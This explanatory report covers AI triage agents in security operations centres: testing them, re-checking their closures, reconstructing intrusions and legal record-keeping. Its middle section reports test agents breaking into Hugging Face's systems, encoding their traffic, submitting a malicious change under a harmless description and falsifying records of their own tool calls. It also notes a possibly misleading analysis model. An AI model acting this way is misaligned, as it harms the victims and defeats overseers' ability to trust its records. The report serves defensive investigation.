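Planted attacks cover only the techniques the testers thought of. If an attack sets off no alert, it reveals a gap in the detection rules but doesn't test triage. Advice in SecurityBrief UK is therefore to combine red-team exercises with reviews of low-severity alerts that software closed and with threat hunting, in which analysts look for suspicious activity without waiting for an alert.

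### Replaying past incidents

A SOC can also turn its past incidents into a fixed set of tests and run them whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt or a search tool. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at Amazon Web Services. The team took 129 incident patterns from the company's records, built a matching cloud environment for each, and repeated the attacks from a separate account. A language model varied details such as names, regions and timing, and security engineers rejected about 15% of the variations because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. This produced 475 attack cases and 319 harmless ones.

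Amazon's agent missed an average of 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) over ten runs. It missed 0.7% of the brute-force attacks and 6% of the cases involving misconfigured systems, so the overall average can hide a weak area. The agent also raised 85 false alarms, although the paper's figures for each type of attack add up to about 100. Begimher and colleagues compare the agent's 97.1% detection rate with 85% to 90% for human analysts, but the human figure comes from general operational data, not the same cases.

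The results typically varied by one to three percentage points from run to run, so a drop from 97% to 96% after a change may be chance. The SOC should run each case several times and compare the versions case by case. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with two models on 300 alerts, the error counts were the same, but their results differed on two alerts.

A replay should also test whether the agent found the evidence. On the attack cases, Amazon's agent reported only 41.9% of the expected facts that went beyond the alert itself. An agent can reach the right verdict by repeating the alert, but it may fail when the alert is less obvious.

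The test has to give the agent only the information it could have had at the time. In the sign-in case, a replay that used the complete mail log would return entries that were missing at 02:23. If the system looks up past cases, as Elastic's does, the test must also exclude the incident being tested, or the agent will find the answer in the analyst's notes.

Some test suites cover less than their size suggests. AiSOC, an open-source project, tests each change against 200 incidents, but these tests check the software around the agents, such as the parts that extract and combine data. Passing them does not show that a new model would recognise an attack.

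Replays also leave out every attack that the SOC never discovered. Adding each confirmed miss to the set gradually reduces this bias. Engineers who adjust a prompt until it passes the known cases may improve the score without improving the agent, so some cases should stay hidden from them.

### A second agent that does not see the verdict

The second-reader check for decision records can cover every closed alert. The second agent receives all the first agent's search results but not its verdict or reasoning. If the second agent would have escalated the alert, the case goes to an analyst. The second agent could also run its own searches and might find evidence the first agent never collected, but this takes about as much work as another investigation.

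Two agents also tend to miss the same attacks. All five approaches in ALERT-BENCH missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, even though each ran its own searches. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed about 9. The overlap may be smaller between different models, and a SOC can measure it by giving both agents the same planted attacks.

A cheaper option is to have a model grade every closure against a checklist. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* recommends this over random samples, and one of its criteria is whether the reasons for closing are well documented and justified. A wrong closure can meet that criterion if the agent writes well, so the grades are more useful for choosing which closures people should re-check than for estimating how many are wrong.

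### Who should re-check

The reviewer should be an experienced analyst who did not handle the case, does not maintain the agent, and has no bonus that depends on response times. In a small SOC, the day and night shifts can check each other's closures. The reviewer should see the alert but not the verdict, and be able to run new searches. Mixing known attacks into the queue keeps reviewers from assuming that every case is harmless, and shows how many attacks they overlook.

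Re-checks also need dedicated time. According to a Cloud Security Alliance article, decision quality falls sharply once a team works above about 70% of its capacity, so reviewers who fit re-checks in at the end of a busy shift will probably miss more.

It helps to wait a day for late logs and then check both whether the alert was harmless and whether the evidence available at the time justified closing it. An agent that closes a harmless alert after one empty search is correct, but the same method will fail on a real attack. Recording unjustified closures gives the SOC many more faults to learn from than recording only missed attacks.

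### What to do after finding a miss

The attack may still be in progress, so the SOC should first declare an incident and respond. It then has to reopen similar closed alerts, starting with those that share the same rule, account, IP address or agent version, and those closed because the same kind of search found nothing. If the agents use past cases as precedents, the SOC should also reopen later alerts whose closure relied on the mistaken one.

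A first review of past records can miss incidents, as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows. In July 2026, the company described three cases in which its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access, according to SecurityWeek. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents, Anthropic found another batch that the scan had not included. That batch contained a fourth incident.

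Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of comparable severity. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method worked, though four cases are too few to estimate a miss rate. A SOC can avoid the original mistake by taking its list of closed alerts from the ticketing system, because a list built from the agent's traces will omit any case that left no trace.

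As with any decision record, the analyst makes the correction in a new entry. If the agent had closed the sign-in alert, that entry might read:

> The closure at 02:24 was wrong. When the agent searched the mail log, the entries ended at 01:43. The complete log shows somebody created a forwarding rule at 02:19. The shift lead reopened the alert at 10:40. Another 31 closures that relied on late logs are under review.

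The case's current status also has to change, or agents that look up past cases will keep treating the alert as a false positive.

Finally, the SOC should narrow what the agent may do. SACR describes four stages of authority: the agent only advises, acts after approval, acts within a written policy, or continues to act within that policy because its results have stayed within agreed limits over time. Each action has its own stage, so the agent can lose the authority to close one type of alert without losing it for others. SACR recommends that a group drawn from the affected teams review failures and any major change in authority. The thresholds below are examples of what such a group could agree in advance.

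| Event | Change in authority | Condition for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| A re-check finds one miss with a clear cause, such as a late log | The agent must escalate alerts with that feature | A corrected version passes the replay, including the missed case |
| A second miss occurs on the same type of alert, or any miss involves a privileged account | The agent may only recommend closing that type | Analysts who cannot see the verdict confirm 299 recommendations in a row |
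| A new version repeatedly misses an attack that the old one caught | The old version stays in use | The new version catches the attack in repeated runs |
| The agent misses more planted attacks than the agreed limit | The agent may only recommend closing any alert | It catches 59 new planted attacks in a row |
| Nobody has done the planned re-checks for two weeks | The agent may only recommend closing any alert | Reviewers have cleared the backlog |

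Narrowing the software's authority to close alerts creates a lot of work for analysts. If a tenth of the 890 daily closures in the invented SOC rested on empty searches, escalating them all would send analysts 89 more alerts a day. At 30 minutes each, that would add about 45 hours to the 62 that people already work each day. The restriction should therefore be as specific as the known cause allows, and engineers should fix the cause quickly. If log entries are late, the software could hold the alert open and repeat the search once they arrive.

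## Reconstructing an incident from the records

A re-check can show that an agent wrongly closed an alert, but not what the intruder did next. To find that out, investigators have to combine logs from many systems into one timeline. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face gave much of this work to AI agents.

Hugging Face has published two accounts of the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. A technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

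### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses language models to triage its security data. According to the disclosure, these models connected several signals that together revealed the intrusion.

The later timeline is less favourable to the software. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, and the signals were not connected while it was running. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives a slightly different account, in which the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

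These versions call for different repairs. If the software never connected the signals, the SOC needs better correlation. If it connected them but assigned a severity too low to page anyone, the SOC needs to change its paging rule. To tell which happened, a reviewer needs a record of each severity the software assigned, when it did so, and when a person first opened the alert.

The attack also ran over a weekend. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed the response, but the disclosure does not say so. It also does not give the times of the first alert or the first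 human response, so nobody can calculate the delay from it.

### How the agents rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face's analysis agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. The company says this took hours, when it would usually take days. The final timeline had about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours to read them all.

The comparison with days is the company's own estimate. Neither the disclosure nor the timeline's summary includes an error rate, so the case is better evidence for the speed of the agents' reconstruction than for its accuracy.

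Hugging Face's summary covers the actions that the company was "able to recover". The attacking agents had worked from a code sandbox that they had taken over outside Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It based the reconstruction on those logs and matched them with records from its own platform. The total of 17,600 actions is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many are missing.

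The agents also had administrator rights on the outside machine, so they could have changed its logs. Hugging Face's own records offer an independent check, but only for actions that touched its systems. According to the daily counts noze reports, 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered production. Hugging Face's internal logs can probably confirm few of these. An investigator should mark every entry that depends only on the intruder's logs. The summary does not include a count of these entries.

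The clusters contain just under three actions on average. Grouping actions makes the record readable, but software may put unrelated actions together or split one step across two clusters. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones, so a cluster labelled "failed attempts" could easily hide one that worked. A reviewer should read every action in a sample of these clusters.

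**Decoding the contents.** The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so an ordinary search of the logs could not read it. The first scan found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that the team found after decoding the traffic. An investigator who had stopped after the first scan would have had a plausible but incomplete list.

The team decoded most but not all of the encoded material, so the final list may also be incomplete. A person should rerun the decoding program on some of the original data and compare the output with what the model reported, because a model may fill a gap with a plausible guess. The report should state how much of the material remains unreadable.

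The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face later corrected its description of the attack's length. The whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half. Dubach points out that the duration determines which logs investigators need to search and which security controls were active at each point.

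A reviewer should therefore check which events start and end each period. The times must also be in the same time zone, and each entry should use the time of the event rather than the time its log arrived. In the invented sign-in case, the log arrived 40 minutes after the event.

Responders use the agents' list of credentials that the intruder touched to decide what to revoke. Including an untouched credential creates some extra work, but omitting a stolen one leaves the intruder a way back in. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. A person should compare the list with an inventory of everything stored on the affected systems, then confirm that each old credential no longer works.

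Hugging Face says its analysis agents distinguished real impact from decoy activity. In a post for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee describes how hard this was. The records were full of the attacking agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, malicious software that hides an intruder's presence. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, thinks the attacking agents fabricated this evidence unintentionally.

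According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the scattered test code from real rootkits. At least for those machines, the AI analysis did not show which was which. Rebuilding was safer, but it erases evidence, so responders should copy the disks first.

Claims that the intruder did not do something are harder to verify, because a missing entry may only mean that the log is incomplete. Hugging Face supported some of these claims with separate records. For example, noze reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and that published software packages still matched their expected fingerprints. When noze reported this, no outside forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's findings.

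### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) describes an unnamed model from a leading US company, while noze reports that the timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

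Hugging Face's explanation is that the filters cannot tell an incident responder from an attacker. Its disclosure does not give the providers' own reasons. One likely reason is that explaining how malicious code works can help someone reuse it, and a provider can judge the purpose from little besides the request and the customer's account.

The same incident also supports using such filters. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

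The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The team ran a compressed version on its own hardware, so the attack data and credentials in it never left the company. But a team that changes models mid-incident may not know how often the new one is wrong, and the tests of AIDA showed how much error rates can differ between models.

Lee recommends testing a local model before an incident, and says a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute. A SOC could give the model the records of an old incident, including the real malicious code, and check whether it answers and whether the answers are right.

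OpenAI has since made at least one exception. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack for METR in August, OpenAI's filters interfered with their analysis too. OpenAI then gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters, and they call this access crucial to their work. But they were working on OpenAI's premises at its invitation, so an ordinary SOC cannot assume a provider would do the same for it during an attack. Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers, but one exception does not show that they have changed their general rules.

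### How METR read the agents' records

Wijk and colleagues studied the attack on Hugging Face using OpenAI's records of its own agents. They spent six days on the premises over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of model use and could remove non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

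The messages came from 1.2 million entries in the storage that the agents had used as a message board. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which divided the work among sub-agents.

These analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They rated each finding's importance from 1 to 5 and wrote well over a thousand pages of results. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but the analysis agents had usually chosen those parts.

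Unlike the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, METR's report measures some of its own uncertainty.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the collection include the agents that wrote the messages? | Trace 100 random messages to their authors | 93 traced to the exact action, 6 to a likely author, 1 not found |
| Are the estimated times right? | Hide a known time and estimate it from others nearby, about 139,000 times | Median error 12 seconds, 99.8% within five minutes, worst about nine hours |
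| Are the findings real? | Review 10 findings of agents considering whether to alert a person | 3 to 6 were real |

If the traces are right, finding one untraced message in a sample of 100 gives 95% confidence that agents outside the collection wrote fewer than about 5% of the messages. The time test is less reassuring than it looks because known times tend to cluster. Wijk and colleagues warn that some time estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be hours off.

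The completeness test had already revealed a serious gap in the transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages, most of those about the attack came from outside that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

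Wijk and colleagues had already submitted two versions of their report when OpenAI provided the larger collection of transcripts. They learned only then that some agents had falsified the record of their own tool calls. They found such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the search missed at least one case they already knew about.

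The analysis agents made other mistakes that took time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious software change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

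Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it doing so, but were not confident that they would have. Where possible, a SOC should use a different model from the one under investigation.

The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. They also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

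Wijk and colleagues agree with Hugging Face on when the attack ended, but not on its motive. The two teams used largely separate records, which makes their agreement on the end time more credible. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the test's solutions, and the five customer datasets that the intruder opened appear related to the test. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, but server logs provide even less. A timeline should therefore label motives as inferences and keep them separate from the actions it records.

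### A procedure for checking an AI-written timeline

Someone who did not build the timeline should check it, and every entry should cite the log lines that support it. The sample sizes below use the formula from the previous section, and we assume each check takes five minutes.

1. **List the sources.** For each log, write down the period it covers, any known gaps and who could have changed it. Mark entries that depend on a log the intruder controlled.
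2. **Check entries against the logs.** Choose 299 entries at random and compare each with the original lines. If all are right, the error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean about 60 wrong clusters in a timeline the size of Hugging Face's. This takes about 25 hours of work. A first check of 59 entries takes about five hours, but can only show that the rate is probably below 5%.
3. **Check the logs against the timeline.** Choose random events from the affected accounts and computers during the attack, including events that the model labelled harmless. Look for each relevant one in the timeline. The previous step cannot reveal omissions, because it starts from what the model included.
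4. **Check every entry that affects an urgent decision.** These include the first entry into the network, the last known action, each stolen credential and each system that the model declared clean. A sample is too risky here, because one mistake could leave the intruder with access.
5. **Test the times.** Compare some entries with the same events in another system's log, especially near the start and end of the attack.
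6. **Rewrite claims that something did not happen.** Each one should name the log it rests on and the period for which that log is complete.
7. **Report the results with the timeline.** State how many entries the reviewer checked, how many were wrong, and how much of the material nobody could decode. Correct mistakes in new, dated entries, as in a decision record.

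## What laws and standards require of the records

After reconstructing a breach, a company may have to prove to a regulator when it learned of the breach and why it acted as it did. The EU AI Act probably does not cover most SOC agents, although people often cite it as the reason to log what agents do. Older incident-reporting rules already apply to many companies, but they contain nothing specific to agents.

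| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Effect on a SOC's records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only for high-risk systems |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Applies through national laws | Important service providers must report significant incidents |
| DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance | Applies since January 2025 | Financial firms must record every IT incident |
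| GDPR, Article 33(5) | Applies since 2018 | Every personal data breach needs a record, even if nobody reports it |
| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Applies since December 2023 | Listed companies must disclose material incidents |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | No final rule by 4 September 2026 | No reporting duty until a final rule takes effect |
| NIST publications | Voluntary for most private firms | A useful checklist |

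### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that an analyst approved each decision to disable an account.

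Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system in their workplace.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as managing staff or protecting critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*,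 2026).

Most of these duties do not apply to a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date until someone significantly changes its design. Replacing the model behind an agent could well count as such a change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Two smaller duties apply now, whatever the system's risk class. Organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems, though they need not guarantee any particular level. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An agent that messages an employee to ask "Was this sign-in you?" should therefore identify itself as an AI system.

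### Whether a SOC agent counts as high-risk

Annex III includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to systems that detect unauthorised access, suspicious email addresses or stolen data. They also limit the infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has designated as critical.

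The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the closest official example to a SOC agent, a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff. The Commission treats this system as outside the high-risk category and notes that it operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

An agent with containment powers could be harder to classify. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, but if it wrongly isolates a computer that helps control the grid, it could cut off power. The definition of a safety component that took effect in July 2026 includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May, predate that change. An operator can reduce both the legal doubt and the danger by giving the agent no permissions over control systems.

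According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human approval does not remove an agent from the high-risk category under the draft guidelines, which treat human involvement as a condition for complying with the high-risk rules.

Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* page has no examples of security monitoring, but it describes software that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to possible mistakes. That software is outside the category because any monitoring of staff is incidental. An agent that reads sign-in logs to find intruders seems similar. An agent that scores employees as potential insider threats and sends the scores to their managers seems much closer to staff evaluation.

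| Agent | Probable class |
|---|---|
| Investigates alerts at an ordinary company | Not high-risk |
| Does the same at an electricity company, separately from grid controls | Not high-risk |
| Can isolate computers that control the grid, at a designated critical operator | Uncertain |
| Scores employees' behaviour for their managers | Probably high-risk |

These interpretations are based on draft guidelines. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

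### Incident-reporting rules

NIS2 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. NIS2 is a directive, so a firm also has to check its own country's law.

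A 2024 implementing regulation sets more detailed rules for some digital businesses, including cloud companies and providers that run SOCs for others. They must assess suspicious events against criteria they set in advance, and reassess them when new information arrives. They must also record their response activities and protect their logs from unauthorised changes. A record of why an agent closed an alert helps these firms prove that they comply with an existing duty.

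Banks and other financial firms report under DORA instead of NIS2. They must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one a month later. DORA also requires them to record all IT incidents, including those too small to report.

Under the GDPR, a firm must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 33(5) requires the firm to record the facts and effects of every breach and the action taken. A firm that decides not to notify should add its reasons to the record, since the authority may later ask for them.

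In November 2025, the Commission proposed another digital omnibus that would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk. It would also create a single place to file reports under several EU laws. The omnibus adopted in July 2026 changed only the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, so these reporting deadlines did not change. Firms should plan for 72 hours unless the GDPR proposal becomes law.

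In the United States, a listed company has four business days to file Form 8-K after it decides that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, so it needs a record of when it considered the question and what it knew. Banking associations petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2025 to withdraw the requirement, which may have changed since.

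CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expected to finish the detailed rule in September 2026 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). On 4 September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie were still advising organisations on how to prepare for its publication (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

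### The sign-in case as a reportable breach

Suppose the example sign-in happened on a Tuesday. At 09:00, an investigator reads the complete mail log and finds that messages containing customers' names and bank details went to the outside address. The firm treats that as the moment it became aware. The table shows the resulting reporting deadlines, ignoring holidays and special weekend rules. No single firm would have to meet all of them.

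| Latest time | Rule | What is due | Decision to document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15:00 | DORA | First notification, if a bank classifies the incident as major at 11:00 | Why the incident is major |
| Wednesday 09:00 | NIS2 | Early warning | Why it is significant, and whether it looks malicious |
| Friday 09:00 | NIS2 | Fuller notification | First assessment of severity and impact |
| Friday 09:00 | GDPR | Notice to the data protection authority | Whether the breach puts people at risk |
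| Friday 15:00 | DORA | Second report, if the first went out on Tuesday at 15:00 | What has changed since the first report |
| The following Wednesday | Form 8-K | Public disclosure, if the company decides on Thursday that the breach is material | Why it is material, and why the decision took until Thursday |
| About a month later | NIS2 or DORA | Final report | Probable cause and corrective measures |

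A CIRCIA report would also be due on Friday at 09:00 if its rule were in force and the incident qualified.

The starting time is open to dispute because the agent suspected a takeover at 02:24. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a firm is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and it may investigate briefly first. The trace helps the firm because it shows that the mail log was incomplete at 02:23. But the decision record included advice to repeat the search at 03:03, and a regulator could ask why nobody did so until 09:00.

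The problem would be harder if the agent had wrongly closed the alert on Tuesday and a reviewer had found the mistake three weeks later. The records would then show that the firm's software had held some of the evidence all along. None of these rules covers whether information held by an agent counts as the firm's knowledge. The SOC should record both when the software received each piece of evidence and when a person first understood that it showed a breach.

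### What NIST and other agencies recommend

NIST's incident-response guidance, SP 800-61r3 (Nelson et al.), leaves the details of record-keeping to other publications. The audit controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, are more specific. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for most private firms.

| Control | What it asks for | In the sign-in case |
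|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | What happened, when, where, its source and outcome, and who was involved | Each search, with its arguments, status and account |
| AU-5 | A warning when logging fails | An alert if the agent runs without producing a trace |
| AU-8 | Reliable timestamps | Times that can be compared with the mail log |
| AU-9 | Protection against changes and deletion | No permission for the agent to edit its trace |
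| AU-10 | Evidence of who took an action | The analyst's signed approval at 02:31 |
| AU-11 | Retention for a set period | A deletion date for the trace and the decision record |

An enhancement to another control, AU-6, calls for correlating records from different systems. This correlation comes closest to testing whether the agent's own log is complete.

NIST's work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its SP 800-53 controls to single agents and groups of agents. Zhao examined two NIST drafts that were current in September 2026. AI 300-1, on documentation, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it would not help a SOC document its approval rules. In AI 200-2, on evaluation, NIST cautions that benchmarks often measure proxies. OWASP, an industry security project, goes further in its 2026 list of agent risks by asking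 operators to log the arguments of each tool call.

*Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection* (2024), guidance from Australia's cyber agency, CISA and other national agencies, recommends storing logs centrally and protecting them from unauthorised changes. An AI agent's trace needs the same protection, although the guidance was not written for AI agents.

### How long to keep the records

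There is no single retention period for a SOC agent's records.

| Source | Period | Who it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | At least six months | Deployers of high-risk systems, once the duty applies |
| NIS2 implementing regulation | A period the firm sets in advance | Listed digital businesses |
| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | Firms that handle card data |
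| Proposed CIRCIA rule (2024 version) | Two years after the last report | Operators that report an incident |
| GDPR | No longer than necessary | Anyone who holds personal data under EU law |

According to the national agencies' logging guidance, an incident can take up to 18 months to discover. A SOC that deletes traces after six months could therefore find an old intrusion and have no way to tell why its agent closed the first alert.

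The SOC could reasonably keep decision records and hashes for 18 months, and full search results for a shorter period unless the case is escalated or disputed. It would then be less able to check old closures, because some of the search results cited in the decision records would be gone. To limit that loss, it could keep the full traces of a random sample of cases for 18 months.

### When records can serve as evidence

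US courts decide separately whether a record is genuine and whether it may be used to prove a fact. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a record by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) allow a qualified person to certify an electronic record or copy in writing, so the party may not need to call a witness just to authenticate it. The certificate for a copy often relies on matching hashes, which show that the copy is identical to the original, but the original could still be false or incomplete.

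Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true, and courts usually exclude it. Many US courts hold that output a machine generates by itself is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. An analyst's note is a person's statement, but it may qualify as a business record under Rule 803(6) if the analyst wrote it around the time of the event, as a regular part of the work.

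In the trace for the sign-in case, the 02:14 sign-in is an ordinary machine record. The empty mail search is good evidence of what the agent received at 02:23, but poor evidence that no mail had left. Rule 803(7) lets a party use a missing entry to show that something did not happen, unless the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. If the log stopped at 01:43, the other side could easily object on that ground.

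The agent's verdict of "suspected account takeover" is closer to an expert's opinion. If a party offers such output without an expert witness, proposed Rule 707 would require the party to meet the reliability test for expert testimony, which calls for sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A SOC would then need evidence such as the agent's error rate on planted attacks.

The committee responsible for the federal evidence rules published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. A new rule normally takes effect on 1 December, after the Supreme Court sends it to Congress by 1 May. Rule 707 still needed several approvals when the comment period closed, so the earliest realistic effective date is 1 December 2027.

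In the EU, national law mostly determines what evidence a court accepts, but EU law presumes that a qualified electronic timestamp shows the correct time and that the data attached to it has not changed. A SOC that already sends its latest hash to an outside timestamping service could gain that presumption by using a qualified service.

### Whether detailed records help the other side

Some lawyers will want a SOC to keep fewer records, because customers or investors who sue can demand them. Calling a record confidential or sending it to a lawyer does not necessarily protect it. In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. A SOC writes its traces and decision records for everyday work, so the same reasoning would apply to them.

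Good records can contain damaging facts. In the sign-in case, the records show that nobody repeated a search the agent had recommended. Re-checks may show that the firm knew its agents missed 4% of planted attacks and kept using them. In its lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds, the US Securities and Exchange Commission quoted employees' internal messages about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025, but by then the company had spent two years defending itself.

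Encryption gives only limited protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a system that can release the keys for three events without exposing the others, but they acknowledge that this works only if the auditor accepts individual keys. If a court orders the firm to hand over a batch key, the other side can read every event in the batch.

If a firm wrote less, its SIEM and ticketing system would still show that the alert arrived and that somebody closed it. The firm would then have a record of the damaging fact but not of its reasons, which weakens the case for writing less. Some of the records are also compulsory under the GDPR, DORA or NIS2.

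Once a firm should expect a lawsuit, deleting records is riskier than never having created them. US courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps from that point to preserve electronic records. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A firm should therefore set a routine deletion schedule in advance and suspend it when a dispute becomes likely.

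The lawyers' concern does justify keeping an analyst's guess about who is legally at fault out of a decision record. Lawyers can assess liability in a separate document, which is more likely to stay confidential. A firm that measures its agents' miss rate also needs to record what it did about the result, because an error rate with no recorded response is especially hard to defend.

### Staff data in the traces

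The trace for one suspicious sign-in contains 90 days of the employee's working hours and the settings of their mailbox. Across thousands of alerts, traces could become a detailed account of how everyone in the company works, even though most of them will have done nothing wrong.

The EU's GDPR allows monitoring for network security, which it counts as a legitimate interest, provided the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. A SOC should assess the privacy risks before it introduces an agent that reads employees' messages, and tell staff what the agent can see. Employees can also ask for copies of their data, so the SOC needs a way to find one person's data across many traces without exposing other people's.

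Some national rules are stricter. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority advised employers to keep email metadata, such as senders, recipients and times, for no more than 21 days as a rule. Longer storage needs a specific justification and may require an agreement with staff representatives. Search 3 requested this kind of data. An Italian SOC that copied the results of every mail search into a trace kept for 18 months could therefore retain metadata well past the limit it had set for the mail log.

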